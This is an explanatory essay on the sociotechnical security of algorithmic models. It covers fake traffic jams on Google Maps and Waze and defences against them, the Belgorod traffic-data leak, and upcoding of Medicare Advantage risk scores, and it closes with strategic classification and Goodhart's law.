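# Sociotechnical security analysis of algorithmic models: proxy data and the weak points of machine-learning pipelines

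## What a sociotechnical security analysis examines, shown on a traffic map

A sociotechnical security analysis examines how someone could attack or abuse a computer system through anything the system depends on, including its data and code, the people who operate it, the organisations that own it and the incentives of the people its output affects. Algorithmic models are programs that turn data about the world into a prediction, a score or a decision. This kind of analysis is useful for them because many run on data supplied by the general public, so someone may be able to mislead a model without breaking into a computer.

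A Berlin art project is a small and mostly harmless example. On 1 February 2020, the German artist Simon Weckert published a video of a red handcart carrying 99 smartphones through nearly empty streets. Wherever the cart went, Google Maps showed a traffic jam. The Next Web's *Artist fakes Google Maps traffic jam with 99 phones* dates the performance to the previous summer. Weckert waited to release the video until the fifteenth anniversary of Google Maps.

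### Ninety-nine phones in a handcart

Phones with location services switched on send their positions to Google, which combines them, without names, into a traffic estimate for each road. Many slow phones on one stretch turn it orange or red on the map, and if the delay is long enough, the navigation function sends drivers another way. The data from the phones in the handcart resembled data from a queue of 99 cars.

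Weckert had the idea at a May Day demonstration in Berlin, when Google Maps showed a huge traffic jam around him although there were no cars nearby. The marching crowd's phones had produced the jam. He concluded that he could create the same effect without the crowd, as he explained in an interview for Android Authority's *One year, 99 phones* (2020). Each of his phones ran navigation and had its own Google account, as well as its own SIM card for a separate connection. He conceded that the navigation may have been unnecessary, since Android phones share location data with Google anyway.

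The map did not react when Weckert stood still with the cart, according to 9to5Google's *Google Maps ‘hack’ uses 99 smartphones to create virtual traffic jams*, which drew on his interview with the *Frankfurter Allgemeine*. He and his helpers often had to pull the cart up and down the same street before a jam appeared. When a driver using Maps went past, the street returned to normal on the map.

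Getting the phones took more than a year. No manufacturer or shop would take part, and Weckert could not afford to buy 99 devices, so he hired some from rental firms and persuaded friends to lend him the rest for a day, along with their accounts and SIM cards. He has kept the date of the performance secret in case Google takes action against those accounts. Some press reports said instead that he bought the phones second-hand.

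Nearly all of these details come from the artist, but other sources support the main claim. Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams* (2020) quotes a Google Maps engineer who wrote that he believed the stunt was possible. Other people have since reproduced it, one with as few as 20 phones. Google did not dispute it. A spokesperson told 9to5Google that the company hadn't "quite cracked traveling by wagon", though it could distinguish cars from motorcycles in several countries, including India, Indonesia and Egypt.

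### The basic terms

A model here is a program that computes an output from inputs, such as the colour of a road on a traffic map from the positions of phones. In machine learning, developers supply examples, such as past journeys and the time each one took, rather than writing the whole rule by hand. A procedure called training then adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples well. The pipeline runs from the collection of data through training and release to the decisions that people or machines make with the output. For a traffic map, it begins with data from a phone and ends with a driver turning off the main road. The larger sociotechnical system includes the people, organisations, rules and software that feed the model, run it and act on its output.

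The target is what a model's owner wants to know or predict. For a traffic map, the target is the delay a driver will meet on a given road. Google cannot observe that delay directly for every road at every minute, so it measures how many phones are on the road and how fast they move. A measured quantity used in place of the target is called a proxy. This proxy is usually a good guide to the target, but in Berlin it was not. Every position that Weckert's phones sent was accurate, but Google wrongly inferred slow cars from slow phones.

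A system's attack surface is all the points where someone can put something in, change something or get something out. In a traffic service, these include phones' location reports, account registration, the accident reports that users type in and the public map, which anyone can read. Some of these points are also trust boundaries, where data or commands pass from a less trusted party to a more trusted one. A location report crosses one when it leaves a stranger's phone and enters Google's traffic estimate.

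A threat model describes what an analyst wants to protect, from whom, and what that adversary knows, can do and wants. In the handcart case, the analyst might want to protect the map's accuracy for drivers on one street. The adversary would be a person who wants publicity, has ordinary phones and valid accounts but no access to Google's servers, and knows only that slow phones turn streets red. He is a participant adversary, meaning that he exploits a system through access it legitimately gives him, so passwords and firewalls do little to stop him.

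Security specialists usually classify harm to a system by which of three properties it damages. Confidentiality means that information reaches only those entitled to it. Integrity means that data and outputs stay correct and free of improper changes. Availability means that the system works when people need it. Weckert's cart damaged integrity, because the service kept running but gave a wrong answer.

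### Three meanings of "proxy"

The word "proxy" has three meanings in the literature on models, and confusing them leads to the wrong remedy. Most often it means a stand-in for a target, as described above.

Writers on discrimination use "proxy" for an input that carries information about a legally protected characteristic such as ethnicity or sex. In a city where ethnic groups live in separate areas, a postcode is a proxy for ethnicity even if the model never receives anybody's ethnicity. The danger is that the model treats groups differently, which can happen even if nobody tampers with the input.

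Finally, security researchers sometimes use "proxy model" to mean an attacker's imitation of a model that the attacker cannot see. The attacker tests an attack on the imitation before trying it on the original. "Surrogate model" is the clearer name, and a surrogate is never among the owner's inputs. A single postcode can stand in for income and also reveal ethnicity, so an analyst may have to examine one input under two of these headings.

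### When a proxy is exploitable

A proxy that measures its target badly is a security problem only if it is exploitable, meaning that someone can change it without changing the target and the gain outweighs the effort and expense. The cart changed the phone data without delaying traffic. A driver who blocks a lane by crawling along it also changes the data, but he causes a real delay, so the map is correct to show it.

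Let *G* be the value of the altered decision to the person who causes it, *p* the chance that the attempt works, and *C* his expected losses from trying, including any punishment. The attempt is worthwhile to him if *pG* > *C*. Formal models of gaming elaborate on this comparison.

In this example with invented prices, a phone with a SIM card costs €15 a day to hire, and the person who pulls the cart costs €150 a day. A cart with 99 phones then costs 99 × 15 + 150 = €1,635 a day, and one with 20 phones costs 20 × 15 + 150 = €450. A café on a parallel street hopes to attract customers from 400 diverted drivers a day. If one driver in fifty stops and each brings in a profit of €5, the café earns 8 × 5 = €40, far less than the cost of either cart. A toll road that collects €3 from each of the same 400 drivers earns €1,200, which would cover the cost of the cart with 20 phones but not the one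 with 99.

These sums assume that the trick always works, but in Berlin one passing car was enough to clear the false jam from the map. If real drivers keep the street green for three quarters of the day, *p* falls to 0.25, the toll road's operator can expect only €300, and even twenty phones are no longer profitable. This offers some natural protection, since a road busy enough to be worth emptying also has many drivers whose phones send data that contradicts the cart's.

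Weckert's gain was an artwork that reached a wide public, and he thought it worth a year of preparation and many favours. The gain need not be money, but to apply the test the analyst has to say who might want the altered decision and how much. The answer is quite different for a bored resident who would like a quiet street than for a company or an army.

### One attacker, many vehicles

Real phones cost money and someone has to pull them, but an attacker who can fake the phones avoids both limits. In a Sybil attack, a single actor poses as many. This threatens any system that counts contributions from accounts or devices as though each came from a different person.

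In *Ghost Riders* (2018), Wang, Wang and colleagues tested how far such an attack could go on Waze, a navigation app that Google bought in 2013. Waze works out congestion from the movement of its users' phones and lets users report accidents, road closures and police. The researchers replaced phones with software that sent Waze location reports for vehicles that did not exist. To avoid affecting real drivers, they worked on remote roads, mostly between two and five in the morning, scanned constantly for other Waze users and stopped when one came near. Their university's ethics board had approved the plan. An earlier version of the study, *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (2015), already contained the core of the attack and the defence.

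With no real users about, one slow virtual car produced a traffic jam on the map. The result held on 18 further roads of different types in five American states and British Columbia. Real drivers complicate matters because their phones report normal speeds, so the researchers sent groups of slow and fast virtual cars past the same spot and compared the speeds that Waze displayed. The figures fitted a rule that gives extra weight to the larger group:

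$$S = \frac{S_{\text{larger}} \cdot N_{\text{larger}} + S_{\text{average}} \cdot N_{\text{smaller}}}{N_{\text{larger}} + N_{\text{smaller}}}$$

Here *N* is the number of cars in a group, *S*<sub>larger</sub> is the speed of the larger group and *S*<sub>average</sub> is the plain average speed of all the cars. If three cars travel at 10 miles an hour and one at 30, the plain average is 15, but the rule gives (10 × 3 + 15 × 1) / 4 = 11.25, which is closer to the majority's speed. The formula is itself a small surrogate model, which the researchers built without seeing Waze's code. Such a rule is sensible for handling an occasional faulty sensor, because it gives less weight to outliers, but it helps an attacker who can create a majority of the cars. In a 50-minute trial, three slow virtual cars that kept returning to the same stretch of road sustained a jam despite two fast ones.

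Google Maps seems to have used some other rule, at least in 2019. If one ordinary car could cancel the effect of 99 phones in a cart, Google was not simply counting phones, and it may have given more weight to movement typical of a car. This is a guess from a single anecdote, though it fits the company's remark about telling cars from motorcycles.

Wang and colleagues ran 1,000 virtual vehicles on Waze from one modest server, using 2% of its processor and 11% of its memory, and sent them slowly along a secluded Texas highway. Waze showed a jam after five minutes and kept showing it for the whole hour of the test. In the invented accounts above, suppose that the software costs €3,000 to write and lasts 300 days, or €10 a day, and that the server costs another €2 a day. The attack now costs €12 a day, so the café with its €40 of extra profit comes out ahead as long as the trick works on more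 than three days in ten. The proxy measures traffic as well as it did before, but many more people can exploit it because moving it costs less.

The study also found a weak trust boundary between two products of the same company. Fake congestion on Waze did not spread to Google Maps, but fake accidents and roadworks appeared there about two minutes later because Google Maps displayed Waze's reports without checking them. An attacker using only Waze could therefore show false reports to drivers who used only Google Maps.

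Waze also failed to protect confidentiality. As a social feature, it showed users the positions of other users nearby, but its servers answered these requests without checking that the person asking was in the area. The researchers tracked their own test device on two simulated trips, one through downtown Los Angeles and one along a highway, and captured all but one or two of the 18 to 20 positions it reported on each trip. Virtual vehicles could in principle have tracked very many people at once, which the researchers considered the more serious danger.

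### Making fake vehicles expensive again

Wang and colleagues examined the usual remedies, which are checks on each device such as e-mail confirmation, text messages and hardware serial numbers. They found all of them weak because the attacker controls the phone, or the program posing as one, and therefore controls the evidence it sends.

Their own proposal relies on a physical meeting between two devices, which software cannot easily fake. When two Waze users pass each other, the server has one phone broadcast a random string over WiFi, and the other phone sends the string back to the server. Because the signal does not carry far, a correct reply is good evidence that the phones were close together. In driving tests at about 65 miles an hour, the exchange succeeded 98% of the time at distances under 80 metres and less than 10% of the time beyond 140 metres.

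Each successful exchange creates a link between two accounts, and over months the links form a network of who has met whom. Virtual vehicles can link freely with one another, but they can link to real drivers only through the physical phones the attacker carries around. The server spreads trust through the network from a few known points, such as the WiFi of a hotel whose location is on record. A short random walk along the links from a trusted point seldom reaches the fake accounts, because few links connect them to real ones. SybilRank, an existing algorithm, ranks accounts by the probability that such a walk ends on them, adjusted for how many links each account has, which places the fakes near the bottom of the list.

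Wang and colleagues tested this on a simulated network of 10,000 real users and 1,000 fakes. They measured success as the probability that the algorithm ranks a random fake below a random real user, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When the attacker connected the fakes to the real network through a single phone, the score stayed above 0.98 even after he had collected 50,000 links. Lowering it to 0.5 took at least 500 physical phones on the roads. At the invented hire price above, those phones would cost €7,500 for each day spent collecting encounters.

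These results come from simulations. The researchers generated the network from general findings about how often people meet, because no public record of real encounters was large enough. They have not shown how the method performs on real traffic or how many drivers would leave the WiFi function on. The principle is still sound. The method makes the proxy harder to change, but does not improve its quality.

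It would not have stopped Weckert, whose phones were real. Soon after the stunt, Kozuch suggested in *99 smartphones create virtual traffic jam in Google Maps hack* that Google could recognise devices that are too close together. *A Robust Framework for Sybil Attack Detection in Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks* (2026) describes a similar idea for networks in which cars radio their positions to one another. Detectors compare trajectories, on the assumption that fake vehicles move much like the real vehicle that generates them. This kind of check suits Weckert's handcart, because its ninety-nine phones shared almost exactly the same path. The phones of passengers on a bus do too, so a service that used the check would do better to count each cluster as one vehicle than to treat its members as frauds. The same paper notes a weakness of the existing detectors, which depend on hand-set parameters to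 separate fake paths from genuine ones.

Simulated congestion remains an open problem. *Sybil-TraceGuard* (2026), a study of Sybil attack detection for connected and self-driving cars, includes it among the four attack types it covers and assumes an adversary who can forge position, speed and acceleration at will. Raponi, Sciancalepore and colleagues (2020) opened their paper on navigation apps with Weckert's cart and called such attacks "road traffic poisoning". The phrase is slightly loose, because poisoning in the stricter sense means altering the data on which a model trains. The cart and the virtual cars falsified the picture of a road at one moment, and the effect wore off when they left.

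A sociotechnical analysis also examines how Waze came to change its app. The researchers first tried to reach the Waze team in 2014 through contacts elsewhere in Google. That failed, but they eventually got through via another Google employee. By October 2015 the app had stopped reporting positions when its user was not driving and had begun to hide where trips started and ended, which cut the location data available to an attacker by a factor of nearly ten. Waze gave battery life as the reason in its documentation. Attackers could still track active drivers, so the researchers took the story to a news outlet. Within a day of its publication in April 2016, Waze responded by disguising the messages between app and server, which the researchers decoded within another day. A Waze product manager proposed working together only after that. The company then removed the fixed identifiers that had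 let someone follow a user from trip to trip. It also added a text-message check, which the researchers bypassed.

### What traffic data gives away

Waze's social feature exposed its own users, but traffic data can also expose people who send none. At about 3:15 a.m. on 24 February 2022, Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control specialist at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies in California, reported a traffic jam on Google Maps near Belgorod, a Russian city close to the Ukrainian border. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The day Middlebury graduate students detected the start of the Russia-Ukraine war* describes how his team watched the red line marking the jam move towards the border. The Reuters report *Google temporarily disables Google Maps live traffic data in Ukraine* (Culliford, 2022) places the observation hours before Vladimir Putin announced the attack.

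The team could have learned little from the map alone, but they already had a radar satellite image of armoured vehicles lined up in columns at that spot. Lewis explained this in Vice's *Google Maps Live Traffic Showed the Russian Invasion of Ukraine*, and Brumfiel (2022) gave the same account on American public radio in *Experts worry about the accuracy of online posts depicting the war*. Lewis also rejected the popular theory that Russian soldiers had left their phones on. The signal almost certainly came from civilians whom the column kept off the road. This breach of confidentiality is unusual because Google had removed names and combined the data, which protects the owner of each phone but not a third party whose position is revealed by the delays he causes.

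On Sunday 27 February, Google confirmed to Reuters that it had switched off the live traffic layer for Ukraine, along with the display of how busy shops and restaurants were, for viewers everywhere. Google said it did this to keep local communities safe and had consulted regional authorities. Drivers using turn-by-turn navigation in the area still received traffic information. The link to Lewis is less certain than many reports implied, because his jam was on the Russian side of the border and Engadget's *Google disables Maps live traffic in Ukraine following Russian invasion* notes that Google did not explain its exact reasons. The decision gave up some availability to protect confidentiality. People planning a journey out of Kyiv lost the overview of the roads, as did anyone abroad looking for military columns or crowds.

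### Whose security

In all these episodes the computers did roughly what their owners had designed them to do. Goerzen, Watkins and Lim (2019) proposed a framework for such cases, called sociotechnical security, in *Entanglements and Exploits*. They wrote about social media platforms, where malicious actors can exploit the ties between technical and social systems that used to be separate, and argued that older ways of thinking about security are poorly suited to this.

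Goerzen and colleagues use the term "referent object" for the thing or group whose security is at stake. Computer security has mostly focused on an owner's machines and data, and national security on the state. Goerzen and colleagues focus on the communities that take part in a system and are exposed through it. If the referent object is Google's service, the handcart caused a few wrong colours on the traffic map and some good-humoured publicity, but if it includes people on nearby streets, who may never have opened the app, the diverted cars count too. Weckert told Vice in *This Man Created Traffic Jams on Google Maps Using a Red Wagon* that a virtual jam can produce a real one somewhere else in the city.

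The other part concerns where threats come from. Goerzen and colleagues hold that threats on participatory platforms are emergent, meaning they arise from the interplay between actors. In a bounded information system, by contrast, an analyst can draw a line around the system, list the entry points and look for the faulty component. In the handcart case, the phones worked, the accounts were valid, Google's software added up what it received, and drivers who took the detour acted reasonably on what they saw. An inspector who examined each part separately would find nothing to repair. The weakness lies in the combination, since anyone can join, Google infers cars from phones, and thousands of strangers act on the inference at once.

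One objection is that this view is too broad. If every community that a system touches can be a referent object, and if threats can emerge from any interaction, then "security" could cover every harm that technology does. The word would no longer help people decide what to fix first. It would also make matters that belong to town planning, competition law or ordinary politics seem as urgent as an attack. Ahlert's (2020) text in *Google Maps Hacks*, which accompanies Weckert's work, suggests how many topics could be included. It moves from the map to holiday lets and the housing market, dating apps, food delivery and the power of those who draw maps.

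The objection is a good reason to hold security analyses to a simple requirement. Each must name an actor who could do the harm, a path for doing it and a party whom the analysis is meant to protect. Holiday lets that push up rents fail this requirement as Ahlert presents them, because nobody is exploiting the map against anyone in particular. They may still be a serious problem, but one that needs a different kind of study. The May Day crowd fails it too. The demonstrators put a false jam on the map without meaning to, which was an error of measurement, and the detour was probably good advice because a car could hardly have driven through them. The handcart meets the requirement, with an artist as the actor, location reports as the path and nearby drivers as the protected party.

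Requiring a path also exposes unchecked claims. In its early coverage of the stunt, Android Authority raised the concern that a fake jam could send ambulances on longer routes. The actor and the protected patient are easy to name, but the path exists only if ambulance crews follow Google Maps and accept its detours. The article offers no evidence that they do. An analyst would have to ask the ambulance service, because published catalogues of attacks can suggest technical paths but can't show whether crews follow the app.

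The requirement does not settle who deserves protection. At Belgorod the actor was a team of researchers, the path was a public traffic layer, and the party that lost its secrecy was an invading army, which most people outside Russia would not have wanted to protect. Lewis observed that the same method would seem less welcome if Russia used it to spot a Ukrainian offensive. The data, the software and the technical part of the analysis would be identical in both cases, so somebody has to decide whose security the analysis serves and write that into the threat model before the work begins.

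## Health-care payment: costs and diagnosis codes as stand-ins for illness

A hospital or insurer that wants to direct help to the sickest people cannot observe illness directly in millions of patients, so American health care has used two proxies: what each patient's care cost and which diagnoses doctors recorded. Both have failed. A hospital programme that relied on cost misjudged how sick patients were, although nobody had tampered with the cost data. Medicare, the federal health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people, misjudges illness from recorded diagnoses partly because the companies that submit the diagnoses earn more when they submit more.

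### A proxy that failed without an attacker

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are limited, so the organisers use commercial software to predict who will need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used product that predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the reasoning that sicker people cost more.

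The researchers obtained the scores and records of primary-care patients at a large academic hospital for 2013 to 2015. The sample contained 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white. The hospital automatically considered patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%. The software did not use race as an input. The researchers compared patients with equal scores by their number of active chronic conditions and by laboratory results and other measurements, such as blood sugar and blood pressure.

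Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cut-off for the top 3% of scores, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. The software still predicted costs well, since Black and white patients with equal scores went on to cost roughly the same. But because access to care was unequal, spending on Black patients was about $1,800 a year lower on average than on equally ill white patients.

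Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing the healthiest white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new models on the same inputs but changed the label, which is the quantity a model learns to predict. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

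The developer then repeated the analysis on a national sample of about 3.7 million insured patients and found the same bias, so it was not peculiar to one hospital. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. A label combining predicted health with predicted cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. That figure somewhat overstates the improvement, because the test counted the same sort of conditions that the new label had trained the model to predict.

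This case does not meet the test of exploitability used for the traffic map, because a patient would have had to run up large medical bills to get a place. Cost was an invalid proxy, meaning that it departed from the target even when everyone behaved honestly. The remedy was to measure something closer to illness.

### How Medicare puts a price on a diagnosis

Traditional Medicare pays doctors and hospitals for each service. Under Medicare Advantage, which covered 55% of eligible people in 2025, the government instead pays a private insurer a fixed amount for each member. A flat amount would reward insurers for avoiding the sick, so the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, multiplies a base rate by a risk score:

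$$\text{monthly payment} = B \times \left(d + \sum_j c_j x_j\right)$$

Here *B* is the base rate and *d* is a demographic term for factors such as age and sex. For each condition *j* in the model, *x<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if the member's records contain it and 0 otherwise, and *c<sub>j</sub>* is the weight CMS gives it. A score of 1 corresponds to average spending in traditional Medicare. Diagnoses from one year determine payment in the next. If a disease has several grades of severity, only the most severe one on record counts.

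At a hypothetical base rate of $1,000 a month, adding a condition with a coefficient of 0.2 to a member's record brings the insurer 1,000 × 0.2 × 12 = $2,400 more a year. By law, CMS reduces all Medicare Advantage risk scores by at least 5.9% to offset heavier coding, which leaves at most $2,258.

The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, gives a similar example with real values for 2022 in *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026). An insurer receives $8,010 a year for an 80-year-old man with uncomplicated diabetes, including $1,284 for the diabetes. Adding a diagnosis of vascular disease to his record raises the payment to $11,630.

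The diagnoses cross a trust boundary when the insurer sends them to CMS. Each must come from a hospital stay, an outpatient visit or a consultation with a clinician, in person or by video, and the patient's medical record must support it. CMS accepts the data and checks a small part of them later. The insurer is therefore in the position of a participant adversary, with legitimate access to the number that determines its income, whether or not it abuses that access.

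Insurers have several ways to find more diagnosis codes. In a chart review, staff search existing medical records for conditions missing from the doctors' bills. In a health risk assessment, a clinician questions and examines a member, often at home. Some insurers also send doctors forms listing suspected diagnoses and pay them to complete the forms. If reviewing a chart costs $40 and one review in ten finds the hypothetical condition above, the expected return is about $226 per chart. An insurer therefore has good reason to search even if it never invents a diagnosis.

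MedPAC cites a working paper by Meyers and colleagues that suggests risk scores can rise without a matching change in health. The researchers followed patients whose doctors joined corporate primary-care practices. The patients' risk scores rose by 25% within two years and 35% within five, but they did not use more care, and scores calculated from their prescriptions did not rise.

### Estimates of the extra payment

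MedPAC compares people in Medicare Advantage with people in traditional Medicare who match them in age, sex, eligibility for Medicaid (the programme for people on low incomes) and whether they live in an institution. It assumes that the two groups are equally ill on average and attributes any remaining difference in risk scores to coding. For 2026, it projects that Medicare Advantage scores will be about 10% higher than those of the matched group. The statutory reduction removes more than half of this excess. The remainder, about 4%, is worth $22 billion out of total payments of about $615 billion that year.

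Newspapers more often quote MedPAC's larger figure of $76 billion, its estimate of how much more Medicare pays for these members than they would cost in traditional Medicare. Favourable selection accounts for $57 billion of that, because people who join private plans tend to cost less than others with the same risk score, even before an insurer has coded anything. Some of this may come from how insurers design their plans, but it is mostly a prediction error and not evidence that anyone has altered a record.

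The coding estimate has changed considerably. In March 2025 MedPAC put the excess in scores for that year at 16%, and a year later it revised the figure to 12%, almost entirely because of newer data. The estimate depends on the assumption of equal health, which is open to doubt, though MedPAC tried adding further characteristics and found that they made little difference. MedPAC also cites several recent studies that used other methods and produced slightly higher estimates.

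The health department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) looks more narrowly at diagnoses that appear only on a health risk assessment, or on a chart review linked to one, with no record that anybody treated the condition that year. OIG's *Medicare Advantage questionable use of health risk assessments* updates earlier work on 2016 data. These diagnoses led to about $7.5 billion in payments for 2023, including $4.8 billion from in-home assessments and the chart reviews linked to them, according to a law firm's summary, King & Spalding's *OIG Issues Report Finding that Medicare Advantage Insurers Received Billions*. Twenty companies received 80% of the money, according to HomeCare's *OIG Reviews Medicare Advantage Health Risk Assessments*.

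This method requires no assumption about the average health of two populations, but it misses any doubtful code that also appears on an ordinary visit. It can also count a real illness that needed no treatment that year. MedPAC's count for 2023, which includes all chart reviews, is about $34 billion for the two sources together, roughly half the total effect of coding before the statutory reduction.

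KFF's *Medicare Program Integrity* reports another official figure, $23.9 billion of improper payments in Medicare Advantage for 2026, or 5.7% of the total. These payments break Medicare's rules, sometimes through fraud and sometimes only because a document is missing. A well-documented diagnosis that a doctor in traditional Medicare would not have recorded adds to MedPAC's estimate but not to this figure.

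### The insurers' reply

Insurers answer that they record illness more fully. Doctors in traditional Medicare are mostly paid by procedure and have little reason to list every condition, so some of the gap reflects their omissions. MedPAC accepts this as one cause but says it often cannot separate the causes with the available data.

Buck (2026), in *MedPAC*, a memorandum for the insurer-backed Better Medicare Alliance, also disputes the size of the gap. She cites an analysis by leaders of CMS, the agency that pays the bills, that puts the coding difference at 1.5 to 2%, against MedPAC's 10%. The source makes this a serious challenge, but the comparison may exaggerate the disagreement. MedPAC's 10% is calculated before the statutory reduction, and Buck does not say whether the lower estimate is too.

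Laboratory evidence is a more direct test of whether the extra illness is real. A study by Oseran and colleagues, cited by MedPAC, used test results and medical records to compare how common certain conditions were in Medicare Advantage and traditional Medicare. Obesity and chronic kidney disease were no more common in Medicare Advantage, but diabetes was. In the data used to set payments, however, another study found that obesity appeared 96% more often in Medicare Advantage and moderate kidney disease 56% more often. For these two conditions, differences in recording are a more plausible explanation for the gap than sicker members, but the comparison cannot show whether the Medicare Advantage records are more complete or inflated.

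Even complete and honest records can lead to excess payment, because CMS estimates the coefficients from traditional Medicare, where records have gaps. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people in traditional Medicare, 200 have a disease. Care costs $14,500 a year for each of them and $10,000 for each of the others, but doctors record only half of the disease cases. The 900 people without the code then cost $10,500 on average, because 100 of them have the disease. CMS therefore sets payment at $10,500 without the code and $14,500 with it.

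Suppose a private insurer enrols an identical group of 1,000 people and correctly records all 200 cases. It receives 200 × 14,500 + 800 × 10,500 = $11.3 million for people who would cost traditional Medicare $10.9 million. The excess is $400,000, or 3.7%, even though every code is accurate. The insurers' reply is therefore a good answer to a charge of fraud, but it does little to justify the extra payment.

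Competition pushes insurers to code more heavily because doing so gives them more money for extra benefits. In an illustration by MedPAC, three insurers cover the same people at the same cost. The one that codes more heavily has $52 per member a month for extra benefits, while a rival with the same quality rating has $15 and even a rival with the top rating has only $49. HMP Global Learning Network's *Medicare Advantage overpayments persist despite new efforts* quotes Scott Sarran, a MedPAC commissioner, on the "irresistible incentives to play the game".

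### Countermeasures

The statutory reduction is the bluntest remedy, because CMS cuts every insurer's scores by the same percentage. In 2024 about half of the organisations in the programme, with 16% of its members, recorded so few diagnosis codes that they lost money from the reduction, while others kept a large gain. MedPAC estimates that CMS would need a reduction of 9.3% in 2026 to cancel the average effect of coding, which would further penalise the organisations that record fewer codes.

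A revised risk model, V28, which CMS phased in from 2024 to 2026, changes the proxy itself. It dropped some conditions that insurers recorded far more often than traditional Medicare did, including angina, and gave all three grades of diabetes the same weight, so that recording a worse grade no longer raises payment. MedPAC estimates that scores in 2024 would have exceeded those in traditional Medicare by about 9% under the new model and 18% under the old one. The insurers that coded most heavily generally lost the most. These are early results, and insurers may learn which remaining codes are worth pursuing. MedPAC found that coding grew faster when an earlier revision took effect between 2014 and 2015.

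From 2027, CMS will ignore diagnoses from chart reviews that an insurer has not linked to a particular visit. CMS's *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026) makes an exception for members who have moved from another insurer and estimates that the change will lower payments by 1.53%. The same document expects the underlying trend in coding to raise risk scores by 2.5%, which is more than the cut. Diagnoses from linked chart reviews and home assessments still count, although OIG has asked for limits on those from home assessments. AHIP (2026), the insurers' trade body, supported limits on unlinked reviews but objected to the combined effect of that year's proposals on funding. CMS then dropped a different proposal, which was to re-estimate the model from newer data.

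Audits are meant to make false codes costly. MedPAC reports that OIG examined diagnoses it considered high-risk in at least 30 contracts and found that medical records did not support 70% of them. The error rate was 96% for acute strokes that appeared on only one doctor's record and no hospital record. Most of those patients had probably had a stroke in the past, and a past stroke brings no extra payment. These rates do not apply to diagnoses in general, because OIG chose suspicious codes.

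CMS's own audits have recovered little. Those for payment year 2007 covered 37 contracts and brought in $13.7 million, because insurers repaid only the overpayments found in the audited sample. Under the alternative, extrapolation, CMS applies the sample's error rate to the whole group it sampled. Suppose auditors check 200 members out of a group of 5,000 and find an average overpayment of $500. The insurer owes $100,000 without extrapolation and $2.5 million with it. An insurer that expects to repay only the smaller sum has little financial reason to remove bad codes.

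CMS adopted extrapolation in a 2023 rule, but the insurer Humana sued, and a federal court in Texas struck the rule down in September 2025. The court objected to how CMS had justified and adopted it. CMS appealed, and on 16 November 2026 it proposed extrapolation again for payment years from 2018 onwards (Legal 500, *RADV Returns To Center Stage In CMS's CRUSH Proposed Rule*, 2026). ABC Money's *UnitedHealth, Humana, CVS slide on Medicare audit, not ratings* (2026) cites an estimate that about $9 billion is at stake for each payment year and says the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

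Meanwhile, CMS has begun audits for every payment year from 2018 to 2024 except 2022. It plans to issue the first findings, for 2018 and 2019, by the end of 2026. For 2020, it samples 35 to 200 members per contract from those its predictive models rank as most likely to have generated overpayments, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMS Releases PY 2020 RADV Audit Methods And Instructions* (2026). Until CMS publishes findings, outsiders cannot tell whether the larger programme deters anyone.

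### Strategic classification

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2016), in *Strategic Classification*, gave this kind of contest a mathematical form. The owner of a model moves first and publishes a rule *f*, which assigns +1 or −1 to any description of a person. Someone whose true description is *x* can present a different one, *y*, at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*). He picks the description that maximises his benefit minus his cost:

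$$\Delta(x) = \arg\max_y \big[f(y) - c(x,y)\big]$$

The owner wants *f*(Δ(*x*)), the result for the description a person submits, to match *h*(*x*), the correct answer for the person's original description. Moving from −1 to +1 is worth 2 units to the person, so he changes his description only if doing so costs less than 2 units. An owner who foresees this can choose a different rule from the start.

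Suppose a lender approves anyone with a score of 600, approval is worth $1,000 to an applicant, and each extra point costs $20 to obtain by tricks that don't change the risk of default. Applicants with 551 points or more will pay to reach 600. If the lender raises the bar to 650, the tricks are no longer worthwhile for those below 600, and the lender again accepts the people it wanted. But applicants who deserved the loan with scores between 600 and 650 must now pay for tricks to get it. An applicant with 610 points must spend $800.

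Hardt and colleagues showed that an owner can efficiently compute a nearly optimal rule when the cost of changing a description depends on the difference between one number assigned to the new description and another assigned to the old. For costs in general, the problem is computationally intractable. Their model also treats every change as gaming, because it keeps the correct answer tied to the original description. But a borrower who pays off his debts both raises his score and becomes a safer customer, which is improvement. To distinguish improvement from gaming, the owner must know whether the target changed along with the proxy.

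Adding a diagnosis to a patient's record does not in itself improve the patient's health, whether an insurer invented the diagnosis or it is a correct one that a doctor forgot to write down. But if a home visit discovers heart failure and the member then receives treatment, the member may benefit from the same search that raised the insurer's income. MedPAC's proposal to exclude diagnoses found only on health risk assessments follows this distinction between recording an illness and treating it, because a later visit for the condition is some evidence that the discovery led to care.

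### Where the formal model fits Medicare

The model's order of moves fits this case well. CMS publishes its coefficients before the payment year, so insurers can calculate what each code is worth, and finding one costs them little. CMS also revises its rule based on how insurers respond, as the owner in the model would. Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model raises the separate question of whether keeping such a rule secret prevents gaming.

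Other parts of the model fit Medicare Advantage badly. In the model, people change their own descriptions, whereas in Medicare Advantage the insurer and the doctor change the patient's, and the patient may never learn of it. The payment also rises with each condition, while the model's outcome is a yes or no. Penalties arrive years later, if at all, and Congress, the courts and public consultation limit which rule CMS can choose. The model also assumes that the owner is trying to recover a correct answer that already exists, but Medicare's coefficients depend on how thoroughly doctors elsewhere fill in their forms.

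Goodhart's law is a shorter statement of the problem. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about monetary policy, that a pattern found in past data usually breaks down when the authorities start to use it as a means of control. The familiar version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Her "target" is a figure that people are rewarded for reaching, which here is the proxy.

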